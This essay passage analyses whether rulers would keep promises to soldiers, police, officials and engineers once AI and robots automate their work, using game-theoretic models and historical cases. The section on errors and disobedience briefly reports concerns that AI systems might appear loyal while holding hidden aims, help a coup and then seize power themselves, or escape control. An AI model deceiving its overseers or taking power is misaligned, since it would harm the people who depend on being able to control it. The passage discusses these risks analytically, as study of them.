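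Whether operators could refuse in practice depends partly on how much they are allowed to decide. A Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not clearly define them. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would fill some of this gap. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the bill's main requirements are that human operators be able to supervise each system, intervene, shut it down and take manual control, and that the systems record how they chose their targets. The bill would also forbid using AI in any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. It otherwise largely endorses autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of them.

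Rules like these keep a person in place who can say no, but that person also needs time to see what is happening. Critics warned at a September hearing in Washington that AI may select targets faster than humans can verify them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). An operator who approves targets without being able to check them might carry out an unlawful order without noticing. The bill also relies on the Pentagon's testing office to confirm that systems work as intended, but the latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

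### Police

Police officers can decide whether a government survives a protest. In October 2000, many Serbian officers ignored orders to use force against a crowd storming the parliament in Belgrade, and the Yugoslav president, Slobodan Milošević, conceded defeat the next day. Kulveit and colleagues argue more generally that a government cannot do too much harm to the part of the population that supplies its security forces, because those forces could overthrow it or stand aside while others did.

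Machines have taken over some of the work of watching and identifying people. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) gives examples from three countries. Moscow's metro used facial recognition to identify Nikolay Glukhin, an activist who had staged a one-man demonstration in 2019. Iran installed cameras to detect women who were breaking its dress code. During the Covid-19 pandemic, China gave its citizens a green, yellow or red health code that could bar them from travelling, entering public places or leaving home. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest. Without the codes, the officials would have needed police officers to keep the depositors away, and some of those officers might have sympathized with them.

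None of this was enough once protests became large. Demonstrations against the pandemic controls broke out in several Chinese cities in November 2022, and on 7 December the government announced its most sweeping relaxation of the rules. It also detained some protesters. In January 2026, millions of people demonstrated across all 31 of Iran's provinces despite the country's cameras. Anastasopoulos and Lian attribute the regime's survival to live ammunition and foreign Shia militias, and say the death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

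The Iranian case shows that a regime can survive a mass uprising if enough armed people are willing to shoot. It also shows that rulers could avoid refusals to shoot without robots. Foreign fighters have fewer ties to a local crowd than local police do, so they may be less reluctant to fire on it. But they expect payment and can leave, and the ruler depends on whoever commands them. Machines that could disperse crowds, arrest people and guard prisoners would free the ruler from these problems too. In the cases Anastasopoulos and Lian describe, software found the suspects or restricted their movements, but people did the shooting and made the arrests.

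### Administration

A ruler with soldiers but no officials may not last long. In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and a nationalist politician, Wolfgang Kapp, declared himself chancellor. Senior civil servants refused to carry out his orders, workers went on general strike, and Kapp gave up after four days. An army of obedient robots would not have helped him collect taxes, pay wages or run the railways.

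Officials also limit what a ruler can do in ordinary times. They interpret the rules they apply, and they can delay an order, leak it or resign. Governments often have legal powers that they rarely use because they lack the staff. Davidson and colleagues point out that cheap AI labour would let a leader use these powers in full against selected opponents, for example by enforcing minor laws that officials normally ignore. They worry especially about bodies meant to check the leader, such as electoral commissions. If AI systems loyal to the leader ran those bodies, nobody inside them would object to a fraudulent count.

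Most administrative work consists of reading, writing and making decisions, so software could take over much of it without robots. The official programmes of late 2026 are more limited. In October the Pentagon launched a pilot that uses AI to manage the classification and handling of sensitive information, because it considers its current procedures outdated (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). Such a pilot could replace some clerks, but it would not let a government do without the officials who negotiate with local leaders or decide which orders to carry out first.

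China has been more cautious with politically sensitive work. It requires large internet platforms to register the algorithms that recommend content, and its rules for generative AI require human review of politically sensitive functions. The government evidently does not yet trust software with these decisions.

The central government also depends on local officials for information. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, these officials have to meet targets for political stability, so they have good reason to hide incidents or exaggerate threats when their superiors want to see vigilance. An AI system trained on their reports will learn these distortions too. The central government could gather more of its own data through cameras and phones. Until it can rely on such data, local officials keep some power over it because they can withhold accurate information.

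### Errors, disobedience and new dependence

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that errors in AI systems create new political risks for autocrats. A system that predicts who will cause trouble needs a threshold for calling someone a risk. With a low threshold, the government punishes and angers many harmless people, but with a high one it misses real opponents. The problem is severe because real opponents are rare. If a system that is 99% accurate scans a million people, of whom 100 are real threats, it correctly flags 99 of them and wrongly flags about 10,000 others. Only about one in a hundred of the people it flags is dangerous.

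They conclude that better AI cannot solve this problem. The arithmetic alone does not prove it, because a system that was 99.99% accurate would flag about 100 harmless people along with the 100 real threats, and a government could easily investigate 200 people. Their other reasons are stronger. People learn to avoid whatever behaviour the system flags, by using coded language or leaving their phones at home, so a system that was accurate last year may not be now.

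Even so, errors of this kind protect ordinary citizens much better than they protect a ruler's supporters. A ruler who monitors his generals is watching a small group of known people, any of whom might have a reason to plot. If 10 out of 200 senior officers are plotting, a system that is 99% accurate will probably flag all 10 and only about two innocent officers. Real plotters would try to hide, so the results would be worse, but the ruler would still have a list short enough to check by hand. Anastasopoulos and Lian say that AI works well when the state already has a suspect. Angering people by wrongly accusing them is also a political risk only if they can do something about it, and as automation advances they can do less.

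AI systems might also disobey. Davidson and colleagues expect some pressure on developers to make military systems follow the law as well as their commander's orders, and a system trained this way might refuse to join a coup. They also consider systems that appear loyal but have aims of their own, which might help a coup succeed at first and then take power for themselves. In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, Veitch (2025) argues that authoritarian states are as likely as democracies to lose control of autonomous AI. Someone might also hack the machines, and if a single developer's AI had designed most of them, one flaw could expose much of the army.

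A ruler who took these dangers seriously would have a reason to keep some human soldiers to protect him if the machines failed. Since he would need their help, he could credibly promise them something in return. But this would benefit only a few people, because a guard that can disable the machines is much smaller than an army. The ruler might also underestimate the danger, especially in wartime, when governments are most likely to deploy systems without adequate testing, and his supporters would gain nothing if the machines then took power.

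Automation may also move power from soldiers and officials to engineers and suppliers. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho 2025) considers a future in which a few companies dominate the AI industry and could cut a country off from systems it relies on, with an effect like that of a national strike. Governments already depend on such suppliers to some extent. Veitch recalls that in 2021 an executive of Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments, described its mission as becoming "the US government's central operating system." Engineers who could shut down a ruler's forces, or secretly redirect them, would have the same power over him that generals have now. He would have to keep his promises to the engineers, but this would not help the generals. The engineers might not keep their position for long either, since a state can take over a company or buy from several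 at once, and Davidson and colleagues expect AI systems to replace people in developing new AI.

### Why partial automation matters

A ruler can become much safer from his supporters by automating only part of his army. Davidson and colleagues point out that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. A few automated battalions around the capital might likewise be enough to defeat a coup, even if most of the army were still human.

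Boix and Svolik's model gives a rough idea of how automation affects promises. Suppose again that governing takes 0.6 of all political power and that the ruler starts with 0.2. The other assumptions also match the earlier examples, including a council and a discount factor of 0.9. As machines take over some of his soldiers' work, the ruler's share of power rises and other people's share falls.

| Ruler's own share of power | Fraction of supporters who must rebel | Chance that they remove him (φ) | Largest share he would keep paying them |
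|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 50% | 50% | 89% |
| 0.30 | 67% | 33% | 80% |
| 0.35 | 80% | 20% | 67% |
| 0.38 | 91% | 9% | 45% |
| 0.40 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The threat of removal disappears once the machines add just 0.2 to the ruler's share of power. Most of the fall in what he would keep paying his supporters comes near the end of that increase. The largest share he would keep paying them falls by 9 percentage points as his power rises from 0.2 to 0.3, and by 45 points as it rises from 0.38 to 0.4. Nobody can measure a real ruler's power this precisely, and different assumptions would give different numbers. But if real bargains behave at all like this, supporters who have lost little so far could still be close to losing everything.

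AI can lower φ without replacing any soldiers. Suppose the ruler still has only 0.2 of all power, so that half of his supporters must rebel to remove him. If surveillance made it easier to find and punish everyone who joined a failed rebellion, raising the value of the punishment from 2 to 3, φ would fall from 50% to 25%, and the largest share he would keep paying would fall from 89% to 73%. This effect could come early, because surveillance of a few hundred senior people is much easier to build than an army of robots.

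Supporters who can no longer remove the ruler may still be able to hurt him by stopping work. A ruler with 0.4 of all power still needs another 0.2 to govern, so the threat of a strike could protect part of their pay. They would become fully dispensable only when machines could do nearly all of their work, which would take far more automation than a few battalions.

Partial automation can also make a ruler less safe. The same battalions could carry out a coup for whoever controls them, and a commander of robots needs to persuade fewer people than a commander of infantry. If the planned US command worked as intended, one officer would oversee much of the country's drone warfare, although the separate service components might leave some control with others. In a dictatorship, an officer with that post would be among the most dangerous people in the country. The ruler would have strong reasons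 to keep his promises to that officer, but much weaker reasons to keep his promises to the officers whose soldiers the machines had replaced.

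## The view that reputation holds rulers to their promises

Supporters who have lost all power over a ruler may still have some protection if he needs other people who can see how he treats his former supporters. A ruler who no longer fears a retired general might keep paying the general's pension, because serving officers would take a missed payment as a warning. Boix and Svolik's model leaves out this motive, because the supporters in it ignore the past.

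Myerson (2008) makes this argument most fully in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*. He argues that a successful leader needs a reputation for rewarding the people who put him in power, and that this reputation depends on those people being able to tell one another how he has treated them. He prefaces the argument with a scene from Shakespeare's *Richard II*, in which the king's uncle warns him that he will "lose a thousand well-disposed hearts" if he seizes the inheritance of his cousin Hereford. The other nobles have lost nothing yet, but they can see that their own estates are no safer than Hereford's.

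### Captains, challengers and the court

Myerson's model describes an island whose ruler collects a steady revenue. Challengers arrive at random, and the ruler has to defeat each of them in battle to stay in power. He relies on captains, who bring their own troops. A captain has to fight before he is paid, so he fights only if he expects the ruler to pay him. The more captains a side has, the more likely it is to win.

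Following Hume's view that government rests on opinion, Myerson assumes that the ruler does not need the captains between battles. Suppose two peasants reach the same ripe field and both want to avoid a fight. If everyone recognizes the ruler's right to decide, he can award the harvest to one, the other will give way, and the ruler can charge for his decision without any soldiers present. The captains have leverage over him only because he will need them when the next challenger comes.

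If nobody reacted when the ruler cheated, captains would never believe his promises and he would have no army. Myerson therefore assumes that a cheated captain will at least stop fighting for him. Myerson calls a leader "absolute" if he deals with every captain separately, so that the others never find out when he cheats one. Such a leader is tempted to stop paying a few captains, since the rest will go on fighting for the same pay without realizing that their side has become weaker. Captains know this, so he can credibly promise to keep only a limited number of them, though he would be better off if he could promise to keep more.

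A court, where the captains meet regularly, solves this problem. Even from an empty seat, the other captains can tell that the ruler has quarrelled with someone. Once they learn that he has cheated one of them, they all stop trusting him. If the court is weak, the captains refuse to fight in the next battle, so the ruler keeps the whole revenue until a challenger arrives and defeats him. If it is strong, the loss of trust brings on a challenge and he falls immediately.

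Because a strong court can remove the ruler, much as a rebellion can in Boix and Svolik's model, a weak court is a better test of what reputation can do without that power.

### How often the ruler needs his captains

Suppose the ruler's revenue (R) is 100 a year and he discounts future income at a yearly rate (d) of 0.05, equivalent to a discount factor of about 0.95. He has 10 captains (n), and so does each challenger, which gives him an even chance of winning (p = 0.5). A battle costs each captain 5 (c). Challengers arrive at an average yearly rate of *a*. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has estimated them for a real ruler.

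The lowest yearly pay (w) for which a captain will fight is

w = c(d + a)/p.

In a quiet period, keeping faith with the captains is worth

(R − nw)/(d + a − ap)

to the ruler, and cheating them is worth

R/(d + a).

A ruler who cheats his supporters is certain to lose his income when the next challenger arrives, while one who keeps his promises has an even chance of surviving each challenge and so can expect his income to last longer.

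If a challenger arrives every five years on average (a = 0.2), each captain needs 2.5 a year and the ten of them cost 25. Keeping faith is worth 75/0.15 = 500, and cheating is worth 100/0.25 = 400, so the ruler pays. The result changes when challengers become very rare:

| Average time between challengers | Captains' total pay per year | Value of keeping faith | Value of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
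| 5 years | 25 | 500 | 400 |
| 50 years | 7 | 1,550 | 1,429 |
| 200 years | 5.5 | 1,800 | 1,818 |

The ruler in the last row cheats even though his captains cost him very little. He will probably be dead long before he needs them, and their threat to desert him in a battle two centuries away is worth less than 5.5 a year. With these numbers, a ruler cheats if challengers come less often than about once in 160 years, or more often than about once every two and a half years. In the second case, the captains demand so much for the constant fighting that a short reign with the whole revenue is worth more to him.

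Myerson proves that a ruler with a weak court will never pay his supporters more than a share pa/(d + a) of his revenue. In the three cases above, this limit is 40%, 14% and 4.5%. In this model, a secure ruler is the least reliable, even though he can afford to be generous, because he hardly ever needs anyone's trust.

If machines could win every battle without captains, cheating the captains would be worth 100/0.05 = 2,000 to a ruler, no matter how often challengers came. If he kept paying them 25 a year, he would have only 1,500.

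Myerson's model has no machines, but it is easy to add machines that win only some battles. Let q be the ruler's chance of beating a challenger with machines alone. The largest share of revenue he will pay his captains is then a(p − q)/(d + a − aq). Suppose challengers come every five years and the captains would still give him even odds. If the machines alone would win one battle in four, cheating is worth 500, the same as keeping his promise, so he has no reason to prefer keeping it. Machines can therefore remove the captains' protection even when they fight much worse than the captains do.

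The captains are safer if they and the machines are stronger together, because their protection depends on how much they raise the ruler's chance of winning. If machines alone would win 90% of battles and the captains would make victory certain, the ruler would pay them up to 29% of his revenue. He has a long and rich future to lose, so avoiding even a one-in-ten chance of defeat is worth a lot of money to him. If the machines alone would win 99% of battles, he would pay at most 4%.

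### Why leaders want a court that can depose them

Myerson's numerical example suggests that a weak court is rarely enough when leaders compete for power. Revenue is 90, challengers come every five years, and doubling a force more than doubles its weight in battle. An absolute leader can recruit nobody against rivals with more than about 12 captains. With a weak court the limit is about 16, and with a strong court about 38. If every leader chooses the force that suits him best on the eve of battle, each ends up with 30 captains and promises them 75 of the 90 in revenue. Keeping that promise is worth 100 to a ruler, but with a weak court he could get 360 by cheating. Captains would therefore believe only a ruler they could depose at once.

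Myerson concludes that ambitious leaders do better if they give their supporters the power to bring them down. This makes his model weaker evidence for reputation than it first appears. The captains share information and react to one another's treatment, but in the competitive case they trust the ruler because they can remove him. If the court's members had no forces that could beat the ruler's machines, the court would be weak, however angry they were. If the machines could also defeat every challenger, the court could not hurt him at all.

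The court also has to control whom the ruler recruits. Myerson points out that a leader who could freely take on new supporters would have no incentive to pay the old ones. In his model, a new captain needs the other captains' acceptance to be sure that they will defend him. Machines do not need this assurance, so the ruler could add thousands without asking the captains.

### When one partner's loss hardly matters

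Medieval merchants faced a similar difficulty. A ruler who robbed a foreign trader would lose the taxes on that trader's later visits. The economic historian Avner Greif argues in *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State* that this loss protects the trader only while trade is small. Once a port is busy, one more merchant's future taxes are worth almost nothing to the ruler, and less than the goods he could seize. A merchant is then safe only if many others would also stay away after he was robbed.

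The loss of trade sometimes made rulers keep their commitments. Around 1050 the ruler of Sicily charged Maghribi traders, who were Jewish, a tariff of 10% instead of the 5% that Islamic law specified. The traders responded by sending their goods to Tunisia, and after a year he removed the extra charge.

But boycotts are hard to sustain. Traders may disagree about whether the ruler has broken his word. As some traders leave, those who remain become more valuable to him, so he can credibly offer to treat them well. Greif thinks that merchant guilds had to discipline their members to stop them from accepting such offers. Von der Fehr and Harbord (2011), in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*, reply that the guilds only needed the power to restrict their membership.

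A ruler's supporters could face the same problem as machines took over their work. Suppose a hundred officers and many machines now do what a thousand officers once did. If the ruler can easily manage without any one of the hundred, no officer can protect himself by threatening to resign. The officers might still protect each other if all hundred would leave together. Milgrom, North and Weingast describe the general principle that a person's standing in a group can guarantee his conduct towards each member, even if any two of them rarely meet. But the group has to matter to him, and a ruler who could replace all hundred officers at once would lose nothing if they stopped trusting him.

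### What others learn from a broken promise

Reputation protects a cheated supporter only if other people find out about the breach, take it as a sign of how the ruler will treat them, and can still provide something he needs. Automation most obviously affects the third condition, but the second is also hard to meet. Myerson notes that courtiers may not care when the ruler cheats people they regard as alien. In that case, reputation does not protect those outsiders, even though the ruler still needs the courtiers' trust.

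People can learn from a ruler's conduct only if they are also unsure what he is like. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, define a player's reputation as the beliefs others hold about his unknown characteristics and use to predict his behaviour. If everyone were certain that a ruler cared only about money, paying a pension would not make them trust him more.

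The economist Reinhard Selten illustrated this difficulty with a chain store that has branches in many towns. In each town in turn, a local firm decides whether to open a rival shop. The chain can respond with a price war, which hurts both sides, or share the market. If everyone is rational and knows that everyone else is, the chain never fights and never acquires a reputation, although common sense suggests that it should fight the first few rivals to frighten off the rest. In the last town there is nobody left to frighten, so the chain will share the market and the local firm will enter. A price war in the second-to-last town would not change this, so the chain will share there too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town, back to the first.

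In *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) found that a very small doubt about the chain's preferences changes this result. Suppose the local firms think there is one chance in a thousand that the chain enjoys price wars, and each will stay out if it thinks a fight is at least 50% likely. Even a chain that dislikes price wars will then fight any early rival, because sharing the market once would reveal its preferences to everyone. The firms therefore stay out as long as more than about ten towns remain. Near the end, the chain has too little left to protect, and its reputation no longer reliably keeps firms out.

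The arithmetic is much the same for a ruler who asks one supporter after another for help and pays each of them afterwards. If a supporter helps whenever payment is at least as likely as not, then one chance in a thousand that the ruler is honest can make a selfish ruler behave honestly until about the last ten supporters. Kreps and Wilson credit Paul Milgrom with the point that reputation can work even if every rival knows the chain store's preferences, so long as each is unsure whether the others know. Similarly, a ruler might keep his word to avoid publicly confirming that he is a cheat, even if every supporter privately thinks he is one.

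These results are reassuring for supporters only while the ruler has many dealings ahead of him. Milgrom and Roberts find that a reputation is worth more, and a player will sacrifice more to acquire it, when he can use it more often and cares more about the future. If automation left a ruler needing the trust of only a handful of people, a reputation for honesty would be worth much less to him.

A ruler might also prefer a reputation for cruelty to one for keeping his promises. *Reputation and Risk in Regimes* (Luo, 2025) models a government that wants citizens to believe it will punish failed revolts harshly, even though punishing people harms the government too. In this model, a reputation for cruelty can deter revolts, provided citizens are also unsure how strong the government is and what other citizens will do. More patient governments are crueller because they care more about deterring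 future revolts. So concern for reputation does not always make a ruler treat people better. If he relied on fear to keep the population quiet, cheating his former officers might even help him.

### When the last round is in sight

Automation could put a ruler in the position of the chain store in the last town. Suppose everyone knows that machines will take over the army's work on a certain date. The ruler will have no reason to reward officers for help just before that date, because he will never need them again. They will expect this and refuse to serve in the final year in return for promises. He then has less reason to keep his promises in the year before, and so on back to the present. As in the chain-store game, some doubt about the ruler's character could sustain the bargain for most of this time, but the bargain would be weakest near the end.

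In practice nobody knows the date, so the ruler and his captains cannot reason backwards from a final year. In Myerson's model with a weak court, suppose again that challengers come every five years, and that each year there is about a one-in-ten chance that machines will make the captains unnecessary. The captains know their pay will then stop, so each demands 3.5 a year instead of 2.5. The ruler expects 2,000 once the machines arrive, if he is still in power. Keeping his promise until then is worth about 1,060 to him and cheating about 857, so he pays. He has more to lose if a challenger defeats him before the machines arrive, because he would miss the chance to rule without captains.

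In this example, reputation makes the ruler pay the captains only while he needs them. A salary would be fairly safe, but a pension that mostly fell due after automation would be worth very little.

This limits one of Myerson's most important arguments, that a leader whom everyone expected to cheat his supporters after winning could not recruit any in the first place. Ambitious leaders would therefore accept limits on their future power to attract help now. Myerson regards Stalin and Ivan the Terrible, who terrorized their own courtiers, as exceptions whose early supporters misjudged what they would do. He thinks the Soviet Union after Stalin, where the party elite had secure privileges, was closer to the normal pattern.

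The argument is strong when supporters get most of their reward after the ruler has stopped needing them. It is weaker when he pays them as they serve, because officers who foresee automation may accept higher pay now in place of a later reward. A ruler may also have recruited his supporters long before anyone thought machines could replace them. Like Stalin's supporters, they misjudged the future, and their mistake gives him no reason to keep his word.

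### Sparing a defeated rival

A ruler also has a reputation with people who might one day defeat him. In *The Killing Game*, a paper that first circulated in 2005, Egorov and Sonin model a series of fights for a throne. The winner of each fight can execute the loser or spare him. A spared rival may try again, so killing him makes the winner's reign more secure. But if the winner later loses the throne, the new ruler will consider his record when deciding whether to spare him. Someone who has killed his rivals is dangerous to leave alive, so a ruler who executes others is more likely to be executed.

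Suppose ruling is worth 100 to a ruler, safe exile 60 and death 0. If he spares his rival, he has a 60% chance of staying in power and can expect to go into exile if he falls, so sparing is worth 60 + 24 = 84. If he kills the rival, his chance of staying in power rises to 80%, but he will die if he falls, so killing is worth 80. He therefore spares the rival purely out of self-interest.

Now suppose machines raise his chance of staying in power to 95% if he spares the rival and to 100% if he kills him. Sparing the rival is then worth 98 and killing him is worth 100. The ruler's record matters only if someone might be able to judge him, and he no longer expects that. These numbers are invented, but whatever the numbers, the ruler in this model shows restraint only if he faces a real risk of losing power.

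A ruler who already has a bad record may be especially eager to remove that risk. In *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, Egorov and Sonin (2026) argue that repression reduces the threat to a dictator but also raises the stakes, so he comes to value loyalty in his subordinates more than competence. Such a ruler would have an obvious use for machines that obeyed only him, even if they did the job worse than people.

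### Who would still be watching an automated ruler

Rulers today need the cooperation of many people beyond their inner circle. In AXRP's interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular that it handed power to a more democratic one. The soldiers could not run the country well without the rest of society's cooperation. Davidson also says leaders trying to concentrate power usually have to justify each step to their supporters, and he expects sufficiently capable AI systems to weaken both constraints.

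Foreign governments would probably still matter to a ruler who had replaced his supporters with machines. They could trade with him, ally with him or attack him, and he could not replace them too. But they would mostly judge him by how he treated other governments. A neighbouring state deciding whether to trust him with a border treaty would learn more from his record on treaties than from whether he paid his officers' pensions. It would care about the pensions mainly if it had guaranteed them or had close ties to the officers.

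A ruler's lenders would watch his finances, and might not mind if he broke a promise to former supporters, since money he no longer paid to retired officers could go toward interest. Some lenders might still worry that a man who cheated his generals would cheat them too. If he owed two years' revenue and this worry raised his interest rate by one percentage point, he would pay an extra 2% of his revenue in interest each year. That could be enough to deter him from breaking a promise of modest pensions, but not a promise of half the benefits of rule.

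An ageing ruler might also honour old promises in the hope that his successor would follow his example and spare his family and their property. But he would not be alive to punish a successor who ignored that example, and the successor would have little reason to follow it unless he too needed someone's trust.

The engineers and commanders who looked after the machines would have the best reason to watch how the ruler treated his former officers, because they could be the next to become dispensable. How much they cared would depend on how he paid them. If he paid them every month and they could shut down the machines when the money failed to arrive, they would not need to trust him, and the officers' fate would have little bearing on their own pay. If he wanted them to work for shares or pensions that fell due after he could do without them, they would need to know how he treated people in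 that position, and the former officers would be their best evidence. He would then have a reason to keep paying the officers, at least until he no longer needed the engineers.

Even then, he might be able to hide what he had done. A ruler who stopped a general's pension could accuse the general of corruption, and the engineers might not know whether to believe him. If he controlled the press and monitored private messages, the former officers would struggle to tell their side. Myerson's captains learn about a breach because they meet regularly at court, and a ruler who no longer needed a court could stop holding one.

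## The view that norms, law or personal values hold rulers to their promises

A ruler who no longer needed anyone's trust would have no reason to protect his reputation, but rules or conscience might still restrain him. This view has three versions. The first is that a constitution helps people act together against a ruler who breaks it. The second is that a ruler cannot rob powerless people without damaging laws that powerful people also rely on. The third is that some people keep their word even when doing so is against their interests and nobody would know if they broke it. Only the third could protect supporters from a ruler who needed nobody.

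### Constitutions as a signal to act together

Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats the protection of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. In his model, a ruler faces two groups who can remove him only if both challenge him. He can therefore rob one group if the other does nothing, and he may share the proceeds with the other group to keep it quiet. The groups have different interests and may disagree about what a ruler is allowed to do, so they struggle to agree on when to resist. A constitution or a pact between elites can settle this in advance by listing the acts that both groups will treat as a breach.

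Suppose that a group loses 1 by challenging the ruler, and that he takes 3 in each period from any group he can safely rob. When he robs group A, group B would avoid losing 1 by not helping. But if A then refused to help B, the ruler could take 3 from B in every later period, a loss worth 27 today at a discount factor of 0.9. So B helps A, and a ruler who expects this robs neither of them.

If machines replace A's soldiers and A can no longer help anyone, B has nothing to gain from A's gratitude. If B can still hold the ruler back alone, it does better to save its strength for its own defence, and if it can't, resisting would be futile. Everyone may still agree that robbing A violates the constitution, but nobody with power has a selfish reason to prevent it. A norm of this kind could therefore stop protecting one group while still protecting others.

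Weingast himself concludes that limits on a government must be self-enforcing. He and Douglass North had earlier applied similar reasoning to seventeenth-century England. According to the summary in PolicyEd's *Why Do Some Democracies Survive While Others Fail?*, they held that a rule has very different effects when the sovereign can readily revise it than when he can't. English kings had a history of forcing people to lend them money and not repaying it. After the revolution of 1688, a king needed Parliament's cooperation to raise taxes, and Parliament had just put a new king on the throne.

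Boix and Svolik doubt that a well-known rule could restrain a very strong ruler just because everyone expected everyone else to defend it. In their 2009 model of secret plots, a rule would affect people's decisions only if it changed supporters' pay, the likely punishment, the challenger's offer or the number of rebels needed.

This criticism is strongest for secret plots. When a ruler cancels an election or closes a parliament, everyone sees it at once and knows that others have too. People's expectations of one another can then matter again, and a clear rule could help them decide to resist, though coordinating only lets them use power they already have.

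### Laws that powerful people also rely on

The economist Robin Hanson is more hopeful about the prospects of powerless people. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), he asks what humans should want from robots vastly more capable than they are, and compares this to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree has few skills to offer the locals, so he mostly needs them to obey the law and leave his property alone. Hanson thinks humans could prosper for a long time under the same law that robots used to keep the peace among themselves, even if the robots did not share human values.

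In *Retiring Humans*, Hanson describes a talk he later gave to about 70 retired people. He reports that many of them thought only empathy stops everyone else from killing retirees and taking their things. He thinks there are economic reasons too. For example, if a government seized pensioners' savings, every worker saving for old age would have reason to worry, and people might stop trusting banks.

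But real retirees have some power. In democracies they vote, often in greater numbers than the young, and many have children who would defend them. Nearly every worker also expects to be old one day, whereas a ruler does not expect to become a retired general. By Hanson's argument, he would respect a general's pension only if people he still needed thought their own property depended on the same rules. They would only need to see that a right like theirs was no longer secure, whereas in theories of reputation they have to draw a conclusion about the ruler's character.

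How well this protects the general depends on where the ruler gets his money. Suppose the pensions of former officers cost 1% of revenue, and all of that revenue comes from taxes on private businesses. If cancelling the pensions frightened business owners into permanently cutting their taxable output by more than 1%, the ruler would lose money. But if state-owned machines supplied 90% of revenue, private output would have to fall by more than 10% before he lost money. If private businesses supplied less than 1% of revenue, he would gain from cancelling the pensions even if every business closed.

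### Whether property would survive human-level AI

In 2025 and 2026, economists and bloggers argued about whether people would keep their property once AI could do all work. Most of them pictured humans living among far more capable AI systems. A ruler's former supporters would be in a similar position, because they too would hold claims that others could easily take by force.

Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and bring lawsuits. They argue that under today's law, humans and AI systems would each do best to disempower or destroy the other, even though the conflict would do great damage. In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi writes that their proposal relies on AI systems still wanting to buy human labour, and tries to do without that assumption. In Assadi's version, humans could live entirely off what they own, and AI systems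 would leave them alone for fear of undermining everyone's property rights.

Assadi's main example is Alaska, which has about $1 trillion in wealth, excluding federal property. The other 49 states could amend the US Constitution to take it, and Alaska could not stop them by force. Assadi thinks they refrain mainly because each would fear being next and because nobody would work or invest under that threat. To show how much damage seizing property can do, Assadi cites the Bolsheviks' attempt to abolish private property after 1917. By Assadi's figures, industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%, although the civil war must account for part of the collapse.

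In the interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Filan (2026) objected that these benefits of property come from protecting people who do useful work. If everyone could tell who works and who produces nothing, taking property from the second group would not discourage the first. Assadi replied that today's useful AI systems might expect newer ones to make them obsolete. They would then be in the same position as the humans, and would regret having accepted that useless owners can be robbed. Filan noted that this reply works only if AI keeps improving and older systems cannot be upgraded.

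The engineers who maintain a ruler's machines might reason the same way about his former officers. But people have often secured their own property while denying others the same protection. The United States protected slaveholders' property while treating slaves as property, and under English common law much of what a woman owned passed to her husband when she married. In 1972 the Ugandan dictator Idi Amin expelled most of the country's Asian minority and gave many of their businesses to soldiers and other supporters. The economy suffered badly, but the people Amin depended on had shared in the proceeds, so they had less reason to object.

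The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, expects something similar of AI systems, which might take human property while still respecting each other's. He says this has often happened to groups that had a lot of wealth but little power. A ruler could take his former supporters' property without suspending the law, which would formally remain the same for everyone. He could tax land or savings so heavily that those who lived off them had to sell up, while exempting the companies he needed.

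Someone also has to enforce property rights. *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*, an essay criticizing economists' forecasts, points out that owning something often means having an entry in a database run by a state or company, ultimately backed by the state's power. Hanson's argument holds only if the enforcer would lose something by no longer enforcing these rights, though he need not be kind. In a dictatorship the enforcer is the ruler, who may want the property himself.

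Assadi concedes that the argument fails if there is only one agent that matters, because nobody else would remain to draw lessons from an expropriation. Assadi is describing a single AI that rapidly surpasses all of human civilization, and considers this unlikely. But a ruler with an automated army and economy could become the only agent that matters within his own country, even if no single AI system became that powerful.

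Even a fairly reliable law may not protect people for long. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* describes a future economy run by "ems", software copies of human brains that think much faster than people do. He hopes that ordinary humans would become its retirees, and that ems would spare them because both rely on the same legal and financial systems. In an exchange published by Econlib (2016), the economist Bryan Caplan replied that small risks add up. If about a hundred generations of ems passed in one human year, and each had a 0.5% chance of robbing humanity, the chance of robbery that year would be around 40%. Hanson answered that he had offered a reasonable hope, not a guarantee. Human rulers act more slowly, but a pension with a 2% chance of cancellation each year would still be more likely than not to end within 40 years.

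### Promises that people could safely break

Supporters with no legal protection would have to rely on the ruler's own wish to keep his word. Economists have tested whether people have such a wish by letting students make promises they could break without being found out.

*Promises and Partnership* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2006) reports an experiment in which pairs of strangers played a game once. If player A opted out, both received $5. If A opted in, player B could either take $14 and leave A with nothing, or roll a die. If B rolled, B received $10, and A had a five-in-six chance of receiving $12 and otherwise got nothing. If A got nothing, A could not tell whether B had taken the $14 or had rolled the die and been unlucky. Without messages, 44% of B players chose to roll. When B players could first write a message to A, 67% rolled, including 75% of those who had promised to do so.

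Charness and Dufwenberg explain this by guilt aversion, a dislike of letting other people down. A earns $10 on average if B rolls. Suppose B minds each dollar of A's disappointment as much as losing 50 cents. If B thinks A is 90% sure of a roll, cheating disappoints A by $9, which feels to B like losing $4.50. Cheating brings in only $4 more, so B rolls. If B thinks A is only 60% sure, the guilt feels like losing only $3, so B cheats. On this account, promises work because they raise expectations that people then try to meet.

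A ruler's guilt about disappointing his supporters would give them little protection once they saw automation coming. If they already expected him to drop them, doing so would disappoint them less, and he would feel less guilty. He could even prepare to break his promise by warning them for years that their pensions were uncertain.

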